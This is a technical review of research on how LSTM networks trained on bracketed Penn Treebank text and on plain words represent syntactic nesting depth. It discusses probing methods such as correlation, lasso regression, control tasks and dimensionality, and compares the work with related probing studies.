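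The examples for Paren+W and Tag+W follow *Toward Understanding of How LSTMs Internally Represent Syntactic Information* (Okamoto, Uchiumi and Mochihashi, 2018), an earlier report in Japanese on the four bracketed versions. In that report, these two versions leave out the brackets around single words. Shibata and colleagues don't mention this, but the two papers have identical results for one analysis of Tag+W, so the format was probably the same.

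In the earlier report, Okamoto and colleagues started with 49,208 sentences, dropped those of 200 tokens or more, and kept 48,609. They set aside a tenth, or about 4,860 sentences, for testing. Shibata and colleagues also tested on a tenth, but chose sentences at even intervals through the corpus, so most of their test sentences come from articles that the network had partly seen in training. This could make the words easier to predict but should hardly affect the counting of brackets.

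They also ran a small experiment on programs from slib, a library for the Lisp dialect Scheme, to check that the results were not limited to English. They prepared this code in the Paren and Tag formats.

Each network had one LSTM layer between a word embedding and a softmax output. Shibata and colleagues trained it for 20 passes through the data and kept the version with the best accuracy on the test sentences. This means the test sentences were not strictly held out, so the prediction scores may be slightly too high. Correlation with depth played no part in the choice.

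Shibata and colleagues print LSTM equations in which the gates receive the context vector. In the earlier report, Okamoto and colleagues used the ready-made LSTM from the software library Chainer, whose gates do not receive that vector. Shibata and colleagues don't name their software, so they may also have used an ordinary LSTM, and the printed equations may be slightly wrong. If so, the gates had no direct access to the unsquashed count, and it is harder to explain how the network could use it.

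### Predicting brackets and sentence ends

Shibata and colleagues first measured how well the networks predict the next token. The table gives precision, the share of predictions of each kind that were right.

| Predicted token | Paren | Tag | Paren+W | Tag+W | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening bracket | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.89 | – |
| Closing bracket | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.96 | – |
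| Sentence end | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Word | – | – | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.49 |

The networks predicted sentence ends especially well in all four bracketed versions, almost never predicting an end that wasn't there or missing a real one. The result for Paren is the most informative because its input has no words or labels that could indicate the end. A Paren sentence ends exactly when every opening bracket has been closed, so the network's vectors must distinguish a depth of 0 from every other depth, even after dozens of tokens.

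Brackets themselves are harder to predict in Paren. Okamoto and colleagues say this is because a string of bare brackets is partly random, so even a perfect model would often guess wrong. Adding words raises the precision for opening brackets from 0.77 to 0.90, presumably because a word such as *of* makes a new phrase likely.

In the other three versions, the network could find most sentence ends without counting brackets. The treebank normally puts the final period just inside the outermost bracket, so a Tag+W sentence typically ends with a period and then "S)". A network that had learned only this pattern would fail on sentences with no final period, so near-perfect scores still suggest some tracking of balance, but they are weaker evidence than the same scores on Paren.

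The networks also seldom confused one closing label with another. In Tag, part of this success is trivial, since "NN)" always comes immediately after "(NN". Choosing between "NP)" and "VP)" is a real test, because the right answer depends on which phrase opened most recently, and a count of open phrases doesn't contain that information. Shibata and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the order of the brackets as well as their balance.

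### One component for the total depth

They then computed the correlation between nesting depth and each component of the context vector. The best component reached 0.9969 for Paren, 0.9978 for Paren+W and 0.9995 for Lisp. Okamoto and colleagues had found 0.998 for Paren and 0.9986 for Paren+W. Neither paper reports repeated training runs, so the agreement between their figures is the best available evidence that the result doesn't depend on a lucky run.

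Correlations this close to 1 are hard to compare by eye. A more useful quantity is the typical error that remains after the best straight-line conversion from component to depth:

$$\text{typical error} = \sqrt{1 - r^2} \times \text{standard deviation of depth}$$

The factor $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ is 0.08 for Paren, 0.07 for Paren+W and 0.03 for Lisp. If the depths in the test sentences have a standard deviation of 3, the component is typically off by about a quarter of a level or less, so rounding would usually give the exact depth.

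Chance can't produce a correlation near 0.99 across thousands of sentences, even though choosing the best of 100 or 1,000 components always inflates the highest correlation somewhat. The component also rises and falls with the brackets in steps of about 1, which rules out a coincidence.

The component's value depends on more than depth. In Okamoto and colleagues' Paren network, it is near −1 after the start-of-sentence token and near −2 once all the brackets have closed, although the depth is 0 in both places. The network has to treat them differently because an opening bracket must follow the first and the sentence end must follow the second.

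### Why labels spread the depth out

No component of the Tag and Tag+W networks matches depth this closely. Labels change what the network needs to track. In Paren, the total depth determines when the sentence ends. In Tag, a network can detect the end of a sentence whose outermost phrase is an S by counting only S brackets, and total depth across all 70 or so categories doesn't help it choose the right closing label. So training does little to favor storing total depth in a single component.

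Shibata and colleagues next looked for the depth of each phrase category separately, which would be more useful. For noun phrases and verb phrases, they plotted category depth against the component that correlated best with it. The component's absolute value rises almost linearly with depth, but its values at any given depth are widely spread, except for noun phrases in Tag. Shibata and colleagues conclude that no single component purely encodes the depth of a particular category. Okamoto and colleagues report that the best single-component correlations for verb-phrase depth are 0.865 in Tag and 0.92 in Tag+W. By the formula above, the typical errors are 50 and 39 percent of the standard deviation, compared with 8 percent for total depth in Paren.

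A second measure, the histogram overlap ratio, concerns only whether a token is inside a phrase of a given category. The researchers draw one histogram of a component's values at tokens inside such a phrase and another at tokens outside, scale both to an area of 1, and measure the area they share. A ratio of 0 means the component's value always determines whether the token is inside, and a ratio of 1 means it gives no information about this. If half of the tokens were inside, the best possible accuracy from that component would be 1 minus half the ratio.

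For verb phrases, the lowest ratio Shibata and colleagues report is 0.28, which corresponds to 86 percent accuracy on a balanced sample. They attribute it to Tag+W, but Okamoto and colleagues found 0.28 for Tag and 0.12 for Tag+W. Shibata and colleagues, whose paper is the later one, may have mixed up the two versions. In their text, they also give a ratio for common nouns in Tag+W, which probably has no NN brackets. Their caption for the common-noun plot names Paren+W, which has no labels. Tag is the most likely source of the common-noun results, since Okamoto and colleagues ran the same analysis on it.

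The best correlation between any component and common-noun (NN) depth is only 0.31, yet one component has an overlap ratio of about 0.07. This is explained by a reset that sends the component to about −1 when the network reads "(NN", whatever its previous value. In the update $c_t = f_t c_{t-1} + u_t$, the forget gate $f_t$ is near 0 and $u_t$ is near −1.

Suppose the component is −1 after every "(NN" and is −3, −2, 0 or 1 equally often at other tokens. The two histograms don't overlap, so you can always tell from the value whether the last token was "(NN". But the average of the other four values is also −1, so the correlation is exactly 0. The overlap ratio can therefore be low even if no straight line relates the component to depth.

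A reset also erases the component's count. This does no harm for common nouns because, as Okamoto and colleagues point out, NN brackets never nest and always close at the next token, so the network can predict "NN)" from the token just before it. The NN component therefore shows that the context vector registers the latest token, and it has little to do with the long-term memory that verb phrases require.

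### Regression on the whole context vector

A linear regression can use all the components at once. For verb-phrase depth, it does much better than the best single component.

| Correlation with verb-phrase depth | Tag | Tag+W |
|---|---|---|
| Best single component (Okamoto and colleagues) | 0.865 | 0.92 |
| Whole context vector (Okamoto and colleagues) | 0.990 | 0.997 |
| Whole context vector (Shibata and colleagues) | 0.983 | 0.995 |

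With the later figures, the typical error is 18 percent of the standard deviation for Tag and 10 percent for Tag+W. In the earlier report, Okamoto and colleagues also tested Tag by counting a token as inside a verb phrase whenever the predicted depth was at least 0.5. This was right 99.3 percent of the time, compared with about 70 percent for always giving the more common answer.

A regression can recover a depth that no single component tracks closely. Suppose one component holds the sum of verb-phrase depth and noun-phrase depth, and another holds noun-phrase depth alone. If the two depths were independent and had equal variance, the first component would correlate at 0.71 with verb-phrase depth and the second would be uncorrelated with it. Subtracting the second from the first gives verb-phrase depth exactly. A trained network presumably mixes many more quantities, such as the depths of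 other categories and traces of recent tokens, and the regression finds the weights that cancel them.

Shibata and colleagues ran the same regression for the nesting depth of *lambda* in Lisp, the keyword that creates an unnamed function. Such functions can contain one another, so lambda depth is a kind of category depth. The correlation was 0.940, which leaves a typical error of 34 percent of the standard deviation. They don't discuss why the correlation is lower, but it may be because lambda depth varies little. If most of the code is at depth 0 or 1, the same absolute error is a larger share of the standard deviation.

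The lambda result also depends on whether the closing bracket of a lambda expression has its own token, which the paper doesn't specify. Ordinary Lisp closes every expression with the same ")", so a network can't find lambda depth by counting tokens and has to track which expression each ")" closes. The Tag format presumably gives lambda expressions their own closing token, in which case counting their opening and closing tokens is enough. A correlation of 0.940 would be far more impressive with the shared bracket.

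### Depth as a difference between token counts

The same consideration applies to all the treebank results. Let $n_t(x)$ be the number of times that token $x$ has occurred up to position $t$. In Tag and Tag+W, the verb-phrase depth is

$$d^{\text{VP}}_t = n_t(\text{“(VP”}) - n_t(\text{“VP)”})$$

and the total depth is the sum of such differences over all labels. Both are linear functions of the counts, with weights of 1 and −1. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, makes this point about strings of brackets and adds that it makes depth cheap to read from any representation that forms those counts.

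A linear probe therefore needs no neural network to predict depth from bracketed input. If the context vector for Tag were replaced with a list of 140 running totals, one for each token in the vocabulary, a regression on this list would predict verb-phrase depth with a correlation of exactly 1, compared with the LSTM's 0.983. The list contains no grammar, not even the pairing of "(VP" with "VP)", which the regression learns when its weights are fitted.

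Jiang trained four-layer networks of several designs to report the current depth of bracket strings, up to a limit of 10. In the transformers, a linear probe recovered the depth perfectly after the first layer, while in the LSTMs and GRUs the depth became readable more gradually across layers. It is less surprising that depth was easy to read in these networks than in Shibata and colleagues', because Jiang trained his on depth itself, while theirs were trained only to predict the next token.

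The objection is weaker for the single-component results. A component that counted only opening brackets would never fall when the depth fell. Since one component of the Paren network has a correlation of 0.9969 with depth, the network must have combined the openings and closings with opposite signs, which it learned to do from next-token prediction alone. The 0.983 from the regression on Tag is compatible with a network that does the same, but also with one that keeps the two counts in separate components, so that the probe subtracts one from the other.

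The network did not have to work out where phrases begin and end in either case, because the treebank's annotators had already marked this in the input. A person who knows no English could compute the depth of a Tag+W sentence by ignoring the words and counting brackets. Shibata and colleagues acknowledge that the brackets give the network syntactic hints, but stress that it has to learn which tokens match. Their Words network received no brackets, so it is a much harder test.

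### Missing baselines

Shibata and colleagues compare the context vector with the output vector and the context-update vector, but don't compare the trained LSTM with anything simpler. The list of running totals would be one useful baseline. An LSTM with its initial random weights would be another, because it would show how much of the correlation comes from training.

An untrained LSTM's score is hard to guess. Okamoto and colleagues initialized the forget gate biases to 0, which puts the gates near 0.5. A bracket's direct contribution to the context vector then halves at every token and falls to a thousandth after ten. This makes the untrained LSTM a poor counter, but recent brackets still carry information about depth. On the twelve brackets of *She said he left*, a single counter that loses half its value at each token has a correlation of 0.58 with the true depth. A probe with 1,000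 randomly mixed components could probably do better by amplifying the small remaining contributions of older tokens. Part of the 0.995 may therefore not come from training, and only an experiment could show how much.

A control task checks for another problem, that the probe might fit almost any target. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang proposed training the probe on targets that have no systematic relation to the network's vectors, so that the probe can learn them only by itself. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control. Control tasks are still in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, warns that when selectivity is low, we can't tell what the probe has exploited.

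For regressions, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), which probed language models for geographical knowledge, uses a ratio of errors instead:

$$\text{error reduction} = 1 - \frac{\text{error on the real targets}}{\text{error on shuffled targets}}$$

Shibata and colleagues did not run this control, but their regression would very likely pass it. With shuffled depths and plenty of data, a linear probe can do little better than always predict the average depth, so its mean squared error is close to the variance of the depth. The error reduction is then close to $R^2$, which for Tag+W is $0.995^2$, or about 0.99. Hewitt and Liang also found that linear probes were more selective than multi-layer ones on part-of-speech tagging, with similar accuracy.

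In *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, Tiwari, Gupta and Hahn (2025) trained small transformers on Dyck-1 and on shuffled bracket languages with two, four and six types. They then fitted probes on 8,000 strings to predict the depth of each type, and tested them on another 2,000. Accuracy was high even for linear probes, and fell to about chance in a control with randomized depths.

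They also ran their probes on a transformer whose weights came from a hand-written counting program instead of training. The probes predicted depth there too, which shows that the method can detect a counter known to exist.

Tiwari and colleagues found that the probes did better the more bracket types a language had. They suggest that with more types, each depth is easier to predict because it changes less often. In Dyck-1, every token changes the depth, while in the language with six types, a given depth changes at about one token in six. The same explanation may apply to the verb-phrase results. Verb-phrase depth in Tag+W stays constant through every word and every bracket with another label, so a probe can score well by tracking a quantity that changes infrequently.

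Shuffling the targets can't separate depth from a general tally of tokens, because it destroys both. A better control would have the probe predict a running total with no grammatical meaning, such as the number of noun phrases opened so far minus the number of prepositional phrases closed so far. The comparison should use tokens at the same position in the sentence, since such totals grow with length. If the probe predicted this total as accurately as it predicts verb-phrase depth, the LSTM would seem to keep a general tally, while much lower accuracy would suggest that it stores depth in particular.

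Shibata and colleagues also don't say whether they scored the regression on sentences they had not used to fit it. How much this matters depends on the amount of data. With $p$ weights and $N$ independent tokens, least squares fits about $p/N$ of the variance of an unrelated target by chance. For 1,000 weights, this is 1 percent with 100,000 tokens but 20 percent with 5,000. The full test set has well over 100,000 tokens in the Tag+W format, so a fit on all of them would leave little room for overfitting, even though neighboring tokens are too similar to count as independent. A fit on a few dozen sentences, like the ones they plotted, would leave much more room for it.

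All their networks were LSTMs. A GRU's limited range should make it a worse counter, but in Suzgun and colleagues' experiments GRUs handled strings of up to 50 brackets almost perfectly, and many treebank sentences are not much longer than that. If a GRU trained on Tag+W also reached a correlation of 0.99, we would learn little from the score about the LSTM's way of adding to its memory.

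## How many dimensions are enough

A regression on the whole context vector predicts verb-phrase depth much better than the best single component does. To find out how many components a probe needs, Shibata and colleagues added an L1 penalty. In the Tag+W network, 51 of the 1,000 components were enough to classify tokens as inside or outside a verb phrase with 99.1 percent accuracy. The other 949 components may still contain information about verb phrases, and predicting depth may require more than 51.

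### How the L1 penalty selects components

A linear regression with an L1 penalty minimizes

$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} (y_t - \hat{y}_t)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|$$

Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2010), in *Regularization Paths for Generalized Linear Models via Coordinate Descent*, solve this by adjusting one weight at a time. Suppose that every component of the vector has mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. To update the weight $w_j$, they first compute the residual, the part of the target that the other components leave unexplained. They then find the least-squares weight $z_j$ for predicting this residual from component $j$ alone, and move it toward zero by $\lambda$:

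$$w_j = \mathrm{sign}(z_j)\,\max(|z_j| - \lambda,\, 0)$$

If $|z_j| \le \lambda$, component $j$ gets a weight of exactly 0. The fitting procedure cycles through the components until the weights stop changing. For yes-or-no targets, it applies the same thresholding to a series of weighted least-squares problems that approximate the logistic regression.

If three uncorrelated components have least-squares weights of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1, a weak penalty of $\lambda = 0.05$ reduces them to 0.85, 0.25 and 0.05. At $\lambda = 0.2$ the third weight is zero. At 0.4 only the first component remains, with a weight of 0.5, and at 0.9 all three weights are zero.

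Statisticians call this series of solutions the regularization path. Its shape indicates how concentrated the information is. If one component were dedicated to verb phrases, accuracy would stay high as the penalty grew, until the penalty removed that component from the probe. Accuracy would start to fall much earlier if hundreds of components each held a small part of the information.

The residual matters when components are correlated, because a component can track the target closely and still get a weight of zero if other components already account for the same variation.

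### Inside or outside a verb phrase

Shibata and colleagues fitted L1-penalized logistic regressions at six penalty strengths, which the table lists from weakest to strongest. Always guessing the more common answer gives about 70 percent accuracy, so the table also gives the share of the possible gain over that baseline, $(\text{accuracy} - 0.7)/0.3$.

| Tag: components kept (of 200) | Accuracy | Share of possible gain | Tag+W: components kept (of 1,000) | Accuracy | Share of possible gain |
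|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82 | 0.996 | 0.99 | 134 | 0.9996 | 1.00 |
| 56 | 0.994 | 0.98 | 100 | 0.9992 | 1.00 |
| 34 | 0.991 | 0.97 | 71 | 0.998 | 0.99 |
| 21 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 51 | 0.991 | 0.97 |
| 8 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 27 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 12 | 0.87 | 0.57 |

The rescaling makes little difference in the upper rows and a large one at the bottom. With 12 components, the accuracy of 0.87 is only a little more than halfway from chance to perfect accuracy. The exact fraction depends on the chance level, which Shibata and colleagues give only as "around 0.7". It would be 0.48 if chance were 0.75, and 0.63 if chance were 0.65.

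Going from 82 components to 8 in Tag lowers accuracy from 0.996 to 0.96, which raises the error rate tenfold, from 0.004 to 0.04.

Accuracy falls gradually as components are removed, so how many are enough depends on how much accuracy you are willing to lose. Among the settings in the table, 8 components for Tag and 27 for Tag+W come within 5 percentage points of the best accuracy. Coming within half a point requires 34 for Tag and 71 for Tag+W.

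Shibata and colleagues emphasize that 5 percent of the Tag+W components are enough for an accuracy above 0.99. The percentage is small partly because the vector is large. Tag reaches the same accuracy, 0.991, with 17 percent of its components, but that is only 34 components, fewer than the 51 used for Tag+W.

The bottom rows probably understate what a few components can do, because the penalty shrinks the weights it keeps as well as removing others. When the weights are very small, the classifier's score rarely crosses the cutoff, so the classifier gives the more common answer too often. Refitting the 12 selected Tag+W components without a penalty would show how much of the loss comes from shrinkage.

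### Why the table does not give a number for depth

The table measures how well tokens can be classified as inside or outside a verb phrase, which is a simpler task than predicting depth. If a probe always predicts verb-phrase depth to within half a level, a cutoff at 0.5 classifies every token correctly. But a component that is 0 outside verb phrases and 1 inside them also classifies every token correctly, and it doesn't distinguish a depth of 1 from a depth of 5.

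Suppose that 30 percent of tokens are at depth 0, 30 percent at depth 1, 20 percent at depth 2 and 20 percent at depth 3. A component that perfectly encodes whether a token is inside a phrase, but not how deep it is, would then have a correlation of only 0.77 with depth. The smallest set of components that predicts depth accurately must be at least as large as the smallest set that accurately classifies tokens as inside or outside, and it may be much larger.

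Shibata and colleagues fit L1-penalized regressions to verb-phrase depth and, for Lisp, to the nesting depth of *lambda*. They only plot the results, next to those for ordinary regression and the best single component, and don't report how many components had nonzero weights. They also rescaled the predictions before plotting them.

Rescaling is reasonable for checking whether predictions rise in a straight line with depth, since shrinkage makes that line less steep but doesn't necessarily bend it. But the rescaled predictions can't show whether the original ones were the right size.

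Shibata and colleagues conclude that a sum of relatively few components can represent nesting depth and that the relationship is approximately linear. The plots can support the claim that the relationship is approximately linear. Showing that relatively few components are enough requires a table like the one above, with correlation or squared error instead of classification accuracy.

### Sufficient is not necessary

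Even a perfect score from one component wouldn't show that the network stores depth only there. Suppose a network's vector is $h = (y, y)$, where $y$ is the depth scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. A linear probe predicts $w_1 y + w_2 y = (w_1 + w_2)y$, so any weights that sum to 1 predict depth perfectly.

Among weights that fit equally well, the L2 penalty, also called ridge, selects equal ones. The weights (0.5, 0.5) have a sum of squares of 0.5, while (1, 0) has a sum of 1. The L1 penalty doesn't distinguish between them, because the absolute values add up to 1 for every split of 1 into nonnegative parts. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, prove both results for identical components in general.

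In practice, the lasso often keeps one copy because the software updates the weights one at a time. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and both weights starting at 0, the first update gives $z_1 = 1$ and sets $w_1$ to 0.9. This leaves a residual of $0.1y$, so $z_2 = 0.1$. The penalty removes that amount, and $w_2$ stays at 0. If the components were in the opposite order, the second copy would get the weight. Breheny, in lecture slides for a University of Iowa course on high-dimensional data, calls this dependence on order "rather undesirable".

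The probe now uses one component and ignores the other. If you delete the component it uses and refit, the remaining copy gives equally good predictions, so either copy is enough on its own. With fifty copies, the lasso could still keep only one. The resulting count of one dimension would be the size of the smallest adequate probe, not the amount of depth information in the vector.

Ridge weights can mislead in the opposite way. According to Friedman and colleagues, ridge regression gives each of $k$ identical components $1/k$ of the weight that one would get alone. If ten components were copies of depth, each would get a weight of about 0.1 instead of about 1, so a search for unusually large weights could miss all ten.

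Components of a trained network are rarely exact copies of one another. Tibshirani (2012), in *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness*, reviews results showing that the lasso has a single solution with probability one when the components have a continuous distribution. Even then, the lasso's choice of components can depend on very small differences.

Suppose the first component has a correlation of 0.98 with depth, and the second is a slightly noisier version of it with a correlation of 0.97. Their correlation with each other, $\rho$, is about 0.99. Once the first component has its weight, the remaining $z_2$ is $\rho\lambda$, just below the threshold of $\lambda$. The second component therefore gets a weight of zero at every penalty strength, despite its strong correlation with depth.

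Selection also depends on scale. If $h = (y, 3y)$, a probe can predict depth with a weight of 1 on the first component or 1/3 on the second, so using the second has a third of the L1 penalty. Kempe and Rosenberg (2019), in slides for a machine learning course at New York University, give the general rule that when two components are proportional, the L1 penalty selects the one with the larger scale.

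This matters for context vectors, whose components have very different ranges. A component that accumulates updates can reach 6 or more, while one that the network overwrites at every token stays between −1 and 1. Unless researchers first scale all components to the same variance, the penalty favors the accumulating ones. Shibata and colleagues don't say whether they scaled the components.

To test whether the selected components are necessary, you could remove them and fit a new probe to the rest. If the other 949 components of the Tag+W vector still gave an accuracy of 0.99, information about verb phrases would be highly redundant. If accuracy fell to 0.7, the 51 selected components would contain everything that a linear probe can use. Subspace erasure repeats this removal with directions instead of components.

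A comparison with 51 randomly chosen components would also be useful. If they also reached about 0.95, the selected set's score would be little evidence of specialization.

### Counting words in a translation network

An earlier experiment on LSTMs gives direct evidence of such redundancy. Shi, Knight and Yuret (2016) studied how a translation network produces sentences of suitable length in *Why Neural Translations are the Right Length*. They trained the network on 12 million English-French sentence pairs. Its encoder reads the English sentence, and its decoder writes the French one. Both have two LSTM layers with 1,000 units each, and each unit has one component of the context vector.

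Shi and colleagues first trained a network with four units per layer to copy strings of *a*s and *b*s. One unit's value fell by about 1 with each letter the network read and rose by about 1 with each letter it wrote. The network ended the string when this value returned to zero. The network sometimes confused an *a* with a *b* in strings of up to 14 letters but always got the length right.

In the full translation network, no single unit counted as cleanly. The researchers recorded the encoder's context vectors at 143,379 words and used ordinary least squares to predict how many words the encoder had read. With all 1,000 components, R-squared was 0.990 in the first layer and 0.981 in the second.

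They then searched for small sets of units that together predict the count well. They extended the best sets found so far by one unit at a time, keeping several candidates at each size. They fit the weights without a penalty, so shrinkage did not affect the scores. The table gives the results for the second layer.

| Units used | R-squared | Share of variance left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.894 | 10.6% |
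| 2 | 0.936 | 6.4% |
| 3 | 0.942 | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.951 | 4.9% |
| 7 | 0.955 | 4.5% |
| 10 | 0.958 | 4.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.981 | 1.9% |

Adding the second unit removes 40 percent of the error left by the first, and adding the next eight removes about a third of the rest. A few units are therefore enough for a good estimate, but adding the other 990 still reduces the remaining error by more than half, so whether ten are enough depends on the precision you want.

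The redundancy is clearest in the first layer. The ten units with the highest individual scores have an R-squared of 0.868 as a group, whereas ten units chosen for how well they predict depth together reach 0.968. Many of the individually best units must therefore carry much the same information, including the same errors, so adding another of them helps little.

The selected sets also change as they grow. For the second layer, the best set of six units that the search found includes unit 928, but the best set of seven has units 433 and 663 in its place. Unit 928 therefore hardly seems necessary.

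Liu, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *LSTMs Exploit Linguistic Attributes of Data*, applied the same kind of regression to a 100-unit LSTM trained to read 300 tokens of newspaper text and then name the middle token. The whole context vector predicted the number of tokens read with an R-squared of 0.998, while the two best individual units scored 0.919 and 0.901. In one plotted example, both units rise steadily until the middle token and then fall to almost 0, as if the network stopped counting with them once it had found the token it needed.

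In both networks, many units together give a more accurate count than any single unit, as with verb-phrase depth. The R-squared of 0.990 in the first layer of the translation encoder corresponds to a correlation of 0.995, the same correlation as for verb-phrase depth in Tag+W.

But the number of words read is an easier target than depth. It rises by 1 at every word, so the network can track it without recognizing any structure. These experiments show that LSTMs spread a count over partly redundant units, but not how many units a network needs for syntax.

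### Components and directions

The L1 penalty counts components, which are the axes of the vector space, but depth can lie along a direction that is not an axis. Suppose each of 100 components contains a little information about depth mixed with other information, and the other information cancels when the components are added. An L1 probe then needs all 100 components, even though depth lies along a single direction, their sum.

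Any linear regression that predicts one number uses one direction, given by its weights. If the regression on the Tag+W vector predicts verb-phrase depth with a correlation of 0.995, one direction is enough for that accuracy, however many components have nonzero weights. The L1 results show how few components such a direction can use without losing much accuracy.

Rotating the space can change how many components contain depth without changing how well an ordinary linear probe predicts it. For example, a 45-degree rotation turns $(y, 0)$ into about $(0.71y, 0.71y)$, so two components contain depth instead of one.

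The axes of an LSTM's context vector are not arbitrary, because the forget gate multiplies each component by its own factor, so the network can keep one component while erasing another. It is therefore reasonable to ask how many components encode depth, but we shouldn't treat that count as the number of independent pieces of information.

The number of directions becomes an informative measure when the target has more structure than one number per word. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tried to recover whole dependency trees from word vectors. Their probe multiplies each vector by a matrix $B$ with $k$ rows, which reduces it to $k$ numbers. They fit $B$ so that the squared distance between two transformed vectors,

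$$\lVert B(h_i - h_j) \rVert^2$$

is close to the number of links between the two words in the tree. In *The chef who ran to the store was out of food*, an example from a companion post, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, *chef* is one link from *was*, and *store* is four links from it even though it is the nearer word in the sentence. To turn the distances into a tree, they connect all the words in the way that makes the total distance as small as possible.

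One of the models they tested was ELMo, which combines LSTM language models that read in opposite directions. Its vectors have 1,024 components. With no limit on $k$, the probe recovered 77.0 percent of the links from the first LSTM layer, and 59.8 percent when a layer with random weights replaced it. Linking each word to the next would recover 48.9 percent. Training the layer therefore helped considerably, though the probe recovered a surprising share of the links without it.

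They then limited $k$. Accuracy rose with the number of dimensions up to 64 or 128, between 6 and 13 percent of ELMo's 1,024, and did not improve beyond that. They found about the same limit for two versions of BERT, a transformer trained to fill in missing words, but did not explain the similarity.

The geometry of the target may be part of the explanation. Take three words in a chain, with one link between neighbors and two links between the ends. The squared distances must be 1, 1 and 2, so the words form a right triangle, which needs two dimensions. On a straight line, the squared distance between the ends would be 4. In general, an exact fit for a tree of $n$ words needs $n - 1$ dimensions, because each link needs its own direction. A 40-word sentence would need 39, whatever network produced the vectors. The probe can get most links right with a less exact fit, but a limit of several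 dozen dimensions is not surprising for this target.

Hewitt and Manning report accuracies for different values of $k$ only for the distance probe, so the limit doesn't show how many dimensions depth needs. They also fitted a depth probe, which matches $\lVert Bh_i \rVert^2$ to a word's distance from the root of the dependency tree. On ELMo's first layer, it identified the root correctly in 86.5 percent of sentences, compared with 64.4 percent for the layer with random weights. Depth could in principle need only one dimension, if the hidden state's component along some direction were proportional to the square root of depth.

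The number of dimensions needed also changes with the type of probe. Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, projected vectors onto $d$ dimensions and trained a small nonlinear network on the result. They found the smallest $d$ with accuracy within 5 percentage points of the best. For ELMo's first layer, they needed 5 dimensions to identify a word's part of speech, 3 to name the type of link between two words and 13 to decide which words are linked.

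The last task is close to Hewitt and Manning's, and the vectors come from the same layer, but 13 dimensions is far below 64. The nonlinear probe classifies each pair of words separately, so it doesn't have to fit all the distances in a sentence at once, and the tolerance of 5 points lowers the number further. Low dimensionality is also not specific to syntax here, since a control task with arbitrary links needed only 17 dimensions. Hernandez and Andreas attribute that result to the control being too easy.

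They also compared directions with components, but only for BERT. Ten directions were enough for parts of speech and for link types. When they removed components one at a time, always taking the least damaging one next, they had to keep more than half of the 768 to stay within the same tolerance. That count is an upper bound on the number of components needed, because a different order of removal might have found a smaller set, and they did not refit the probe after each removal.

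Shibata and colleagues fitted a new probe at every penalty strength, which gives a small set of components a much better chance of performing well. The difference between dozens of components in their LSTM and hundreds in BERT may therefore come largely from the method. Testing whether LSTMs concentrate syntax in fewer components than BERT would require running the same selection procedure on both.

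## Predicting depth in networks trained on plain words

Plain text contains no brackets to count, so a network that reads it has to infer from the words where phrases begin and end. Recovering depth from its vectors is therefore better evidence that it has learned some syntax. With plain words as input, Shibata and colleagues found a positive but weaker correlation with verb-phrase depth. Lakretz and colleagues predicted the open-node count in another LSTM with an R-squared of 0.85, on data where word position was almost no help. Neither group tested an untrained network, and untrained LSTMs do surprisingly well on similar tests.

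### Why even a perfect reader would make errors

The words so far often don't determine the bracket depth. At *the*, three phrases are open in *She knows the man*, but at least four are open in *She knows the man left*, because *the man* is the subject of a second clause.

The best a left-to-right network can do is predict the average depth over the possible continuations. If 70 percent of them put *the* at depth 3 and 30 percent at depth 4, the best prediction is 3.3, with a mean squared error of 0.21. The average of this unavoidable error over all words limits how well any probe can do:

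$$R^2_{\max} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \mathrm{Var}(d_t \mid w_1 \dots w_t)}{\mathrm{Var}(d_t)}$$

If depth has a variance of 4 and the unavoidable squared error averages 0.5, the highest possible R² is 0.875, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.94. So a network trained on plain words could track phrases as well as possible and still fall short of the 0.995 correlation that Shibata and colleagues got with labeled brackets.

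Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, give an idea of how much later words matter. They trained classifiers on LSTM vectors to predict each word's part of speech and its supertag, one of 1,327 labels that specify how a word combines with its neighbors. In *Soon she was running the office*, the supertag of *running* indicates that the verb takes an object, which a forward-reading network has not yet reached at that point. Compared with a pair of models of the same total size that read in opposite directions, a forward language model was 8 percentage points less accurate on supertags but only 2 points less accurate on parts of speech.

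The open-node count depends less on later words, but it can still be ambiguous. In *I shot an elephant in my pajamas*, the count at *in* is 4 if the speaker is wearing the pajamas, because *an elephant* has already merged into one item. If the elephant is wearing them, the noun phrase is not yet complete and the count is 5. Lakretz and colleagues avoided such cases by generating sentences with unambiguous structures.

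### The result for newspaper text

Shibata and colleagues trained their Words network with dropout, a standard way to reduce overfitting by randomly setting some values to zero. The rates were 20 percent for the word embeddings and 50 percent for the output vector. They mention dropout only for this network, so it probably differs from the bracketed networks in training as well as in input.

They present the result for verb-phrase depth in a single plot comparing ordinary regression, L1-penalized regression and the best single component. They report that the correlations are lower than with bracketed input but still positive, and that the whole context vector gives the smallest error of the predictors they compared. Their abstract says that context vectors "still correlate well" with phrase structure, but they don't give the correlations, so it is hard to know how well. They also don't report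 how many components the L1-penalized regression kept. A few dozen were enough to classify verb phrases in Tag+W, but we can't assume that they are enough here.

A positive correlation is easy to get, because verb-phrase depth tends to rise through an English sentence. In *She said he left*, the depths are 0, 1, 1 and 2, which have a correlation of 0.95 with word position. LSTMs track position well. Shi and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both used LSTM vectors to predict how many words the network had read, with an R-squared of at least 0.99. The regression on the Words network could therefore get a positive correlation from position alone, and Shibata and colleagues did not test for this.

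The correlation may also be weaker because the network had too little training text. The treebank has fewer than 50,000 sentences. Zhang and Bowman's smallest training set had 1 million, and their tagging accuracies still tended to rise with more sentences.

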